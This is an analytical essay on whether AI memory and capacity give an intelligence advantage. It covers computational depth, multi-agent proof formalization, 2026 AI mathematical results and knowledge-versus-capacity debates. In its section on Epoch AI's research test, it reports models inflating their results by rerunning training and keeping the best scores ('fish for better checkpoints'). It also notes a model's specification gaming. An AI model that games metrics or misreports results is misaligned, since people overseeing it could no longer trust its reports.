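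Written reasoning adds rounds of computation. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can process a conclusion from the top layer again, starting at the bottom. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a model that must answer at once can solve only problems that suit very shallow parallel computation. If it can write enough intermediate steps, it can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

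Each token a model writes also carries little information, at most about 17 bits if the model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. So a machine that reasons in writing has a serial bottleneck somewhat like a person's, even though it has vast parallel hardware and gets through many more tokens per second.

Lack of depth doesn't explain every failure to answer at once. In Hou and colleagues' point-scoring problems, models often went wrong after three to seven changes to a score unless they could write out their steps. Adding up seven changes in pairs takes only three rounds, and models have dozens of layers, so they probably had enough depth but had not learned to add in pairs. Better training could fix that without having them write out their steps, but a chain of a thousand steps that each depend on the one before would still be too long for a single pass.

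### The cost of relating everything to everything

The number of ways to combine items grows much faster than the number of items. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2^n subsets, so 20 items have 190 pairs and 1,048,576 subsets. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to put all 20 in order.

Extra hardware helps with some of these much more than others. Suppose a machine can handle at most 20 items, and then gets a million times as many processors.

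| What the machine has to examine | Number for 20 items | Items it can handle with a million times the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 190 | About 19,500 |
| Every subset | 1,048,576 | About 40 |
| Every ordering | 2.4 × 10^18 | 24 |

More processors could greatly help a machine that only has to compare pairs of items, but one that had to examine every subset would need twice the hardware for each additional item.

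In a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, Phil Goetz suggested that the amount of computation required might explain why human working memory is so small. He wrote that if the mind matches every concept it is holding against every other, the work probably grows with the square of the number of concepts. If it tries every ordering of the concepts against the variables in a rule, the work grows with the factorial of that number. Going from five items to nine would mean trying 362,880 orderings instead of 120, about 3,000 times as much work. Paul Christiano described a similar model, in which the brain automatically explores all combinations of two concepts, or perhaps all subsets. He thought a larger working memory of this kind would need a great deal of computation but was possible in principle.

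The suggestion is ingenious but speculative. Nine items make only 36 pairs, which a brain with billions of neurons should handle easily, so comparing pairs can't explain a limit of four unless each comparison takes extraordinary effort. Trying all the orderings could explain it, but neither of them offered evidence that the brain does this. Language models already compare hundreds of billions of pairs of tokens when they read a million-token text, at a price that customers will pay. If Musslick and Cohen are right, the limit comes from interference and may have little to do with the number of comparisons.

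### Searching without trying every combination

A good searcher checks only some of the possibilities. Suppose the lawyer sorts the 1,000 clauses into 50 topics of 20 clauses each and compares only clauses on the same topic. She then has 50 × 190 = 9,500 pairs to check instead of 499,500. But if she files the notice clause under "termination" and the delivery clause under "supply", she will never compare them. A machine with enough processors could check every pair, so parallel processing is most useful when nobody knows in advance which items belong together. For this reason, Gwern, an independent writer, has proposed that a model could search pairs of ideas in the background.

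Another method is to rule out many combinations at once. If two of 20 proposed clauses can't both be in a contract, a single comparison rules out every set that includes both, which is 262,144 of the 1,048,576 subsets. Chunking also reduces the work. *Draft/WIP*, a forum post about working memory and intellectual progress, describes an idea with 30 moving parts, which nobody can think about until they find a way to see it as having fewer. Thirty parts have more than a billion subsets. If they fall into five groups of six that affect each other only as wholes, there are 64 subsets in each group and 32 subsets of the groups, or 352 in all.

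Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes an argument that skeptics sometimes make, that even a very powerful AI could not do much more than people can because the difficulty of many problems grows so steeply. According to the essay, this argument depends on many doubtful assumptions and ignores the extra resources an AI could acquire. It also ignores the possibility that a small advantage in intelligence brings a large reward. For example, a chess player who is slightly better at every move wins most games, even though neither player comes close to examining every possible game.

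Mathematical results about hard problems are also limited in scope. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that they mostly concern methods that must solve every possible case, and how the work grows as the cases get larger. The best known of these questions, P versus NP, is still open. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Even if the answer is no, many individual cases could be easy. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of points, for example, may have no quick method that works for every case, and 20 points allow about 60 million billion trips. Yet in 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and colleagues found the shortest trip through 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter.

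Such shortcuts rely on structure in the problem. Cipher designers leave as little structure as possible, so someone trying to guess a key gains little from insight. Most problems in law, science or business probably have a lot of structure. On those, a mind that knows where to look may do better than one with a million times as many processors. This weakens both the case that intelligence requires huge capacity and the claim that the number of combinations to search will keep machines close to human level.

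### What teams of AI agents could divide up

Two mathematical projects from 2026 show how much of a large intellectual task many copies of an AI can share. In each project, the agents formalized a known proof, which means they rewrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They had to include the steps that a proof for human readers leaves out because they seem obvious.

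In August, dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long. The agents' version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and took about six billion tokens to write. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without a break would have needed almost two years.

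The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps all the theorem statements in one shared graph, with links showing which results each proof uses. The agents consulted the graph to decide what to prove next, and could search plain-language descriptions of the theorems for results to reuse. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University whose members helped build Prove2Me, calls the shared structure a simple but key idea. Anthropic adds that the structure helped make up for the agents' deteriorating memory, so the team depended on a good external record as well as on having many agents.

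The graph allowed so much parallel work because an agent can use a theorem before anyone has proved it. Suppose C follows from A and B. Once the agents have settled the exact wording of all three, one can prove A, another can prove B, and a third can show that C follows from them, at the same time. Serial depth hardly matters for this kind of work because a known proof already supplies the intermediate results. In the example of the yearly prices, nobody could start on year ten without the price for year nine.

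Settling the wording of statements was harder to divide among agents. Relying on a false statement could waste an agent's work, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this caught several false statements early. Hidden dependencies were another problem. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a lemma another agent had labeled as a few days' work required a theorem by Kenneth Ribet, which the project had estimated would take months. The agents also sometimes greatly overestimated how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of another major theorem, and they finished it that evening.

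Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians wrote its proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which formalized the proof in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines. The initial plan divided the proof into 108 milestones. The plan also had about 380 smaller tasks, according to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

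One part of the published proof could not simply be translated. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found an error in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem and took another route. According to 虎嗅网, a key claim in a 1986 proof was false, and the repair required a new theorem. Axiom worked it out with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, building on ideas Solomon published in 1976. The other agents could keep using the Unbalanced Group Theorem in the meantime, but if it had turned out to be false, everything that relied on it would have been in doubt.

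Neither project measured how much faster the team was than one agent would have been, but a separate effort led from Tsinghua University did make such a comparison. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a Chinese newspaper report (韩, 2026), describes how this effort formalized four theorems on the way to the same classification, each building on the one before. The system ran independent tasks in parallel but made any change that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as working without parallelism.

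By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 4.2 means that at most 24% of the work was serial. The proof had 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependencies had 458 layers. If every statement had taken equally long and each layer had to be finished before the next began, unlimited agents could have worked about 66 times as fast as one. The actual speedup was far smaller, perhaps because the system had a limited number of agents, a few statements took much longer than others, or it had to make some changes one at a time. The system also couldn't plan everything at the start, because it had to find out from the literature which earlier results it needed.

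All three projects followed proofs that people had already found. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a lot about what formalization can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Wiles, by contrast, had to find the proof. In 1993, two months into the review of his first version, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year trying to close it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and was about to give up when he realized that an approach he had discarded earlier would work. A hundred copies of Wiles might well have returned to that approach sooner, since they could have tried many ideas at once. But they could not have divided up the lemmas on the first day, because nobody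 yet knew which lemmas the repair would need.

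## Is general intelligence held back by capacity or by knowledge?

The bottleneck on general intelligence seems to differ from task to task and to change as systems improve. By 2023, language models had been trained on much of published mathematics, but they began to settle famous open problems only in 2026, so a lack of knowledge can't have been the only thing limiting them. Yet in October 2026, leading models failed to match a recent human-invented training method, even when they already had knowledge of how it worked.

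The argument's third premise depends on what holds general intelligence back. If intelligence is mostly knowledge, a machine that forgets nothing becomes more intelligent as it accumulates knowledge. But if intelligence depends on capacity, a perfect memory helps only if the machine can also relate more things at once. More knowledge or capacity may help little if the machine lacks time to search or a way to tell good ideas from bad ones.

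### Lenat and Feigenbaum on knowledge

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum made the classic case for knowledge in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 conference paper they expanded in 1991. Their "Knowledge Principle" holds that a program must know a great deal about the world it operates in to perform a complex task well. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. One such program, Stanford's MYCIN, chose antibiotics using a few hundred rules and a simple method for chaining them. In a 1979 test, outside experts rated its choices at least as highly as those of Stanford's specialists.

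Expert systems had no knowledge outside their field, however. One of Lenat's examples was a medical program that would diagnose measles from a description of a rusty car. He and Feigenbaum therefore added a "Breadth Hypothesis", which says that in unexpected situations an intelligent system also has to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with specific facts from distant fields. A lawyer who meets a new kind of clause might reason from the general principle that contracts put a risk on whoever can best insure against it, or remember a similar rule about lost cargo.

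On this view, much of what looks like fluid intelligence is crystallized intelligence applied broadly. If so, a machine that forgets nothing could get better at unfamiliar problems just by learning more.

Lenat tested the idea with Cyc, a project begun in 1984 in which people spent decades entering common sense into a computer by hand. Cyc grew to millions of statements but never showed general intelligence. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because hand-written logical statements leave out a lot of what people know. Language models acquired far more knowledge from text and became far more capable.

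### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks that language models know too much. In an October 2025 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that models pick up both facts and general methods for solving problems by predicting the next token across the internet. He believes that models rely too much on the facts, and so do badly when a task differs from what is common online. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason, plan experiments and look things up.

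Karpathy's main example came from nanochat, a small ChatGPT-like system he had just written. Eight chips had to combine their results during training. Programmers normally use a standard component for this, but he had written his own. The models he used as assistants kept misunderstanding the code and trying to replace his version with the standard component.

He also pointed out that a model can repeat a random sequence after training on it once or twice, which no person could do. He considers people's weaker memory an advantage because it forces them to look for general patterns. The leading models had about a trillion parameters, but he guessed that in 20 years a core with a billion could hold a productive conversation and would know when to look something up.

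Even this core, with a billion parameters, could store 3.6 billion bits at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. That is over three times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. Karpathy also wants the core to keep basic general knowledge, because a mind that has to look everything up can't think in its head.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepts that smaller models are cheaper to run but doubts that knowledge gets in the way of intelligence. He thinks a version of himself that was just as clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb". He sees knowledge and varied context as part of thinking. He grants that people with exceptional memories can struggle to benefit from them, because their working memory is still limited and they don't filter what they store.

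Mowshowitz has seen models make the same kind of mistake as the one with nanochat. He thinks it is reasonable for a model to expect the standard component, because hardly anyone writes their own. But telling the model otherwise doesn't override the expectation. This looks like the interference that Wang and Sun measured, in which old values crowded out the current one. A good programmer also knows the standard component but can ignore it once a colleague explains that the code doesn't use it. If interference is the problem, models need better control over their knowledge rather than less of it.

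### Taking knowledge out of a model

If Karpathy's proposal is right, a model can lose much of its knowledge and still reason well. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested something close to this. They removed the parts of a model's weights that, when changed, had little effect on its predictions averaged over all texts. This targets parts that store one memorized passage, because changing them affects only that passage, whereas changing parts that support general skills makes predictions worse on many texts.

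The edited models lost most of their ability to recite text from their training. They did about as well as before on logical reasoning and on questions about a text they were given, but worse on arithmetic and on recalling facts without a text. So reasoning can be separated from memorized text to some extent, as Karpathy hopes, but some of what people call reasoning depends on stored facts. Arithmetic may have suffered because a model that has lost its multiplication tables can't do long multiplication. The experiment mostly showed that reasoning survives the loss, whereas Karpathy suspects it would improve.

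A small model can make up for missing facts by looking them up. In 2022, Gautier Izacard and colleagues at Meta gave Atlas, a model with 11 billion parameters, a searchable copy of Wikipedia and other web text. After training on 64 example questions, it answered over 42% of a set of factual questions correctly, 3 percentage points more than a model with 540 billion parameters and no search.

Factual questions are the easiest case for this method, since it's clear from the question what to search for. The conflict between pages 40 and 410 of the contract is harder. A core that had never learned that minimum terms can clash with notice periods would have no reason to search for a notice clause when it reached page 410. A library can't fully replace the knowledge needed to suspect a problem and start searching.

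### Why models that knew so much had discovered nothing

Patel raised a problem for the view that intelligence is mostly knowledge. He asked why models that had memorized nearly the entire body of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. A moderately intelligent person with that much in memory, he said, would notice, for example, that two things cause the same symptom and that this points to a cure. *Dwarkesh's Question*, a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, quotes his question in full.

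People have made discoveries this way. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and others that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers, have unusually viscous blood. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson was the first to connect these findings, and he suggested fish oil as a treatment. Language models were trained on both kinds of paper and had the broad knowledge that Lenat and Feigenbaum wanted.

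The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the post, had joked in 2023 that the models had probably made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". By 2025 he was less sure. Patel told him nobody had given a good answer.

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern offers two explanations for why language models haven't produced major new ideas. The first is that a model's weights are frozen, so it can't learn from its own work. People with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, are similarly limited, and Gwern knows of none who has produced a major new idea. The second is that models think only when someone gives them a task, while people's minds keep working in the background, which is why a solution can come to them in the shower.

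To show what is missing, Gwern describes a "day-dreaming loop" that a language model could run whenever it has nothing else to do.

1. The system picks two ideas at random from its memory.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a research question.
3. A second prompt asks a model to act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
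4. The system stores the best results, where later rounds can combine them with other ideas. It can also train on them.

The loop processes only two ideas at a time, but it can still combine three by storing a link between A and B as a new idea, then combining that idea with C in a later round. It would miss a set of three ideas in which no two are interesting together, but Gwern thinks such cases may be too rare to matter. If so, a mind with a very small working memory could reach complicated ideas, given a good long-term memory and enough time. Cowan similarly suggests that people build large chunks out of small ones.

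The main drawback is cost, because nearly every pair is useless. Gwern uses people to estimate a rough upper bound of 20 times the cost of ordinary use, though the essay also mentions that the cost per task could rise a hundredfold. A memory of a million ideas has about 500 billion pairs. If each pair took 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, examining them all would cost $500 million. Examining a random sample would be more practical. If one pair in a million led to something valuable, each discovery would cost about $1,000, which is a low price for a research laboratory but far too high for someone who wants help with an email.

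The critic may be a bigger problem than the price. If it wrongly approved one in a thousand useless connections, a million pairs would produce about a thousand bad ideas for each good one, and someone would have to sort them. Gwern relies on the fact that judging an idea is usually easier than having it, but how much easier varies a lot between fields. A computer can reliably check a formal proof, but finding out whether fish oil works takes a clinical trial.

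### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

Patel's premise is no longer true. In February 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, by Feng, Luong and colleagues, presented a first set of research papers that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, had helped produce. Later that year, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of function can always be reversed. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), the model found such a function in three dimensions that sends several inputs to the same output, so it can't be reversed.

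More famous problems followed between October and December. OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Its models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's Claude refuted the same hypothesis separately. In December Claude also answered a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, which the Spanish site Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

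The best known result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced on November 20. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for the distribution of prime numbers lie on one line. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a solution around 2035 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

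### How the models found them

The most detailed account of how a model worked comes from a smaller result in August. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

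Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but it did not prove the hypothesis. Two of the copies developed the main ideas, and 13 others contributed to them. Another 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". In total, Claude wrote 31 million tokens, about as much text as 155 copies of the 500-page contract.

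The proof combined two lines of research, one from a recent series of papers by four mathematicians and the other from a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Patel had asked for this kind of connection, and nobody had asked Claude to make this particular one. But Claude was working on a problem it had been given and did not choose its ideas at random, so this was not daydreaming in Gwern's sense.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also combined published ideas in some of the ten results the company announced in August. One was the first example of a group (a mathematical object that describes symmetry) that simpler groups can't approximate in a certain way. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), the main step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the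 same time elementary". Another result used an argument from a 2016 paper without crediting it, and one of that paper's authors accused OpenAI of misconduct. OpenAI said it would update its paper.

The magazine concluded that the model's strength was its patience in fitting pieces together, not a profound leap. That may be true of these results, but the distinction is not very sharp, since people called it a discovery when Swanson fitted two published pieces together. All ten results together cost $2,000 in tokens, so this kind of search costs far less than one might expect from Gwern's estimates, at least when a system knows which problem it is trying to solve.

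Human guidance mattered more in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge writes in the note announcing it that he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to the right setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him.

The proof descends from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem about polynomials. To show that an equation has few solutions, one builds a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros. If each solution counts as a zero m times over, which mathematicians call having multiplicity m, then

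**number of solutions ≤ D / m**

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there can be at most 100 solutions. A higher multiplicity gives a stronger result. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, which works for polynomials but has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

Alpöge wanted to replace it with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetrical function from one setting to another. Each link would substitute for one more degree of multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, or 1,000 links when X is a million. Alpöge expects this to astonish other mathematicians. He admits he has little mastery of the kind of mathematics it uses, which Claude handled for him.

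The work also built on what others had just found. Mowshowitz dates it from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16, a span of 41 days. Michael Rubinstein's guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists the published results it relies on. The original proof ran to about 17 million lines. Five days after the proof was announced, others at Anthropic posted a version with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the length. A person would hardly have found the original version, because people need to compress an argument before they can think about it.

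### Recall, search or guidance

Recall was clearly necessary, since the August result and the Riemann proof both drew on a wide literature. But it wasn't enough, because earlier models had read most of that literature without making such discoveries. Newer models are better trained, and they can reason in writing for much longer, run many attempts in parallel and check their own work. The accounts of these discoveries don't show how much each factor contributed, and no one has published a comparison that separates the improvements.

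Claude sometimes needed no guidance. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Claude found the central algorithm for refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input. In the Riemann proof, someone who had planned since his student days to work on the problem chose the direction, and it is hard to say whether Claude would have found it alone. According to TechSpot, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said of the August result that the problem had needed a "new real idea". But Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* (2026) reports that he saw no way to get from the approaches behind that result to the full hypothesis. The November proof took a different route.

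Gwern's explanation about frozen weights now looks weaker, because neither Alpöge nor Anthropic describes any change to Claude's weights while it worked on these problems. A model that can't learn permanently can apparently still make a major discovery if it keeps good enough records during one project. It is unclear whether such a model could then build a career's worth of expertise on that discovery.

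Gwern's other explanation has held up better. In nearly all these cases, someone chose a famous problem and asked a model to solve it, whereas Patel's imagined doctor notices a cure without looking for one. There is still little evidence that models often make such unprompted discoveries.

### Changing how long a model works and what it keeps

Controlled comparisons give clearer evidence than famous proofs because they keep the model's knowledge the same and change something else, such as the amount of computation. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a difficult high-school mathematics competition with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Hou and colleagues got an even larger gain on their point-scoring problems when they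 let models write out their steps.

Performance also depends on what the model keeps during a task. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a comparison using ARC, a series of tests built around unfamiliar puzzles. The official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions from its context too. When testers kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of removing it, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote a sixth as many tokens, presumably because it no longer had to work out the same things again.

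This is some of the best evidence for the argument's third premise, because a better memory almost tripled the score on puzzles meant to require fluid intelligence, with no change to the model's weights. But the testers made two changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. They also compared a model that kept losing its own reasoning with one that didn't. A person who forgot every thought after each move would do badly too, but someone with an ordinary memory might not gain as much from a perfect one.

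### Epoch AI's test of AI research

Better memory and more knowledge helped much less in a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (David Owen and Lynette Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

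On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also slowed training, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If chance alone makes scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two points too high. In its notes, Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

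Epoch AI then tested whether knowing the answer would help. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and both recalled details of it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but abandoned the attempt after several experiments went badly. Giving a model the paper's text didn't close the gap either. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

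The test is limited to a single method, and published methods are ones that worked. Its inventors may have had many failures that the test doesn't count, while each model had only one project in which to succeed. Another test gave a more favorable result for a similar model. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post, describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Fable added new ideas to an earlier record-holding program. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small adjustments, such as cutting the number of passes through the training data from 10.5 to between 9 and 9.75. Fable was also good at specification gaming, which means exploiting loopholes in the rules.

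Still, the striking contrast with mathematics may be due to the quality of the feedback. A proof checker gives an exact verdict on each step with very little time or compute. A training run takes hours and gives a noisy score, so a model can test far fewer ideas and can more easily misjudge which ones work. A better memory would help it avoid repeating experiments but would not make any single result more reliable.

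### Humanity's First Exam

Models also make mistakes on questions that require little knowledge and little reasoning. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, their average fell to 86%.

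A drop of that size doesn't require a serious gap in ability. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are random, will get five questions in a row right only 86% of the time. But the same error rate matters a great deal in long projects, because the model would get 100 steps in a row right only about 5% of the time unless it caught its errors along the way.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text, as one would expect if the model had misread the picture. More memory wouldn't correct this, because the model would remember the misreading. The questions were chosen because models find them hard, so the 73% figure doesn't mean that most mistakes in ordinary use come from vision. But it does show that models can have a weakness that neither knowledge nor longer reasoning repairs.

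### Bottlenecks that move

A simple model shows how the same improvement can matter a lot for one system and hardly at all for another. Suppose that a research project succeeds only if a system has the knowledge it needs, finds the right idea, carries it out properly and can tell whether it worked. If these are independent, then

**chance of success = knowledge × idea × execution × checking**

where each term is the probability of getting that part right. The numbers below are invented.

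| System | Knowledge | Idea | Execution | Checking | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 5% | 50% | 80% | 1.9% |
| With perfect knowledge | 100% | 5% | 50% | 80% | 2.0% |
| With a long search for ideas | 95% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 19% |
| With a long search and better execution | 95% | 50% | 95% | 80% | 36% |

Perfect knowledge barely improves the original system, because a lack of knowledge wasn't limiting it. A long search makes the system ten times as successful. Execution then becomes one of its weakest parts, and improving execution nearly doubles the new success rate.

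This roughly fits what has happened. The models that puzzled Patel had plenty of knowledge but little opportunity to search. In mathematics, longer reasoning and reliable checking gave models that opportunity within about two years. In AI research, where checking is slow and noisy, knowing the method in advance was not enough.

The parts are not independent, which is Mowshowitz's point about knowledge. Someone who knows more also has more ideas and notices more errors. If perfect knowledge doubled the chance of finding the right idea in the second row, the success rate would rise from 2% to 4%, a much smaller gain than the one from a long search. The table would look different for a system that knew very little, such as a billion-parameter core without a library. For that system, Lenat and Feigenbaum would be right that knowledge comes first.

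The same reasoning may explain why working memory predicts intelligence so well in people. On short tests of unfamiliar problems, capacity is likely to limit people most. A research project takes months and allows notes, so capacity probably matters less relative to other abilities.

Whether a perfect memory would make an AI more intelligent therefore depends on what else the AI can do. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on ARC once the software stopped deleting its reasoning. But Fable 5.1 already remembered the method it was supposed to build, and a perfect record of its failed experiments would not have included the reasons they failed.

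## How large is the advantage over people with notes, computers and colleagues?

The advantage seems to be large in tasks that require connecting many recorded details, and small where chance decides much of the outcome. In 2026 an AI system solved more than twice as many very hard medical cases as physicians with reference materials, but a team of ten forecasting bots only tied with ten professional forecasters. Neither result shows how much memory contributed, because broader knowledge or better reasoning may also have helped the systems.

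The argument's fourth premise was that people can't get the same gain from tools. Whether this is true depends partly on which tools people may use, and on whether they have to understand the answer or only get it right.

### Deutsch's case that only speed and memory differ

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks the premise is false in principle. He explained why to Patel in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*.

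1. A brain can run any program that a computer can run, given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call such a machine Turing-complete.
2. The hardware of two such machines can therefore limit them differently only through speed and memory capacity.
3. People can add both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
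4. A special brain region for something like mathematical insight would make no difference, because it would also be a kind of computer. An artificial device that sent the same signals to the rest of the brain could replace it.
5. So people can in principle have any thought that an AI can have.

The remaining differences are in software, meaning what a mind has learned and wants to learn. In a literacy survey, a fifth or more of American adults could not do tasks such as totaling a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch thinks nothing in their hardware prevents it, except in cases of brain damage. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

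Deutsch even guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. Apes have less memory, but he points out that people never use all of theirs at once. While he is talking, he isn't using his knowledge of how to play the piano. This is a weak reply to Cantlon and Piantadosi because the piano example concerns long-term memory, while their explanation of human intelligence depends on how much information an animal can relate at one moment.

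Critics object that the first step requires more memory than anyone has. A strictly universal computer has unlimited memory, while brains and AIs have finite memory, and the AI's limit may be higher. Deutsch accepts that time and memory limit people in practice. Those limits can be severe. A person who did one step of a calculation per second on paper, without sleeping, would need 63 years to do what a processor running at two billion steps per second does in one second.

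Deutsch answers that the person should use the processor. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

A harder objection is that people may be unable to think with the memory they add. Someone with an endless notebook could follow the rules for computing an enormous number and still have no idea what the result means. A small child could learn to manipulate the symbols of formal logic without knowing what they are for, and could not work out the rules again after forgetting them. Patel also doubted that people can expand their memory "arbitrarily and easily".

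Hardware that merged smoothly with a brain might overcome this objection, because the person would use the added memory in thinking just as they use their own. But Deutsch's argument shows only that such hardware is possible. It gives no reason to expect that people will have it by the time machines have much larger memories.

People can often compete with a machine by getting the right answer, even without fully understanding it. A law firm that uses software to find every conflict does as well as a mind that sees them all at once, even if no partner could hold them all in mind. Understanding matters more for checking an answer. Alpöge could trust even the parts of the Riemann proof that he had not mastered because a computer had checked them, but no such checker exists for a business strategy.

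### A sheet of paper and a library

In the 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant doubted his claim that machines would clearly have better working memories. The participant argued that if working memory is like a sheet of paper for jotting things down, people can already use real paper. If it involves actively juggling ideas, the participant saw no special reason why machines should be much better at it.

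Another member replied that machines are faster by many orders of magnitude. An ordinary PC's RAM can hold a library's worth of text, the member said, and the PC can read or overwrite all of it within seconds, while writing it out by hand would probably take longer than a lifetime. That estimate is, if anything, too low, since 32 gigabytes of RAM can hold about five billion words, which a person writing 20 words a minute, day and night, would need about 500 years to copy.

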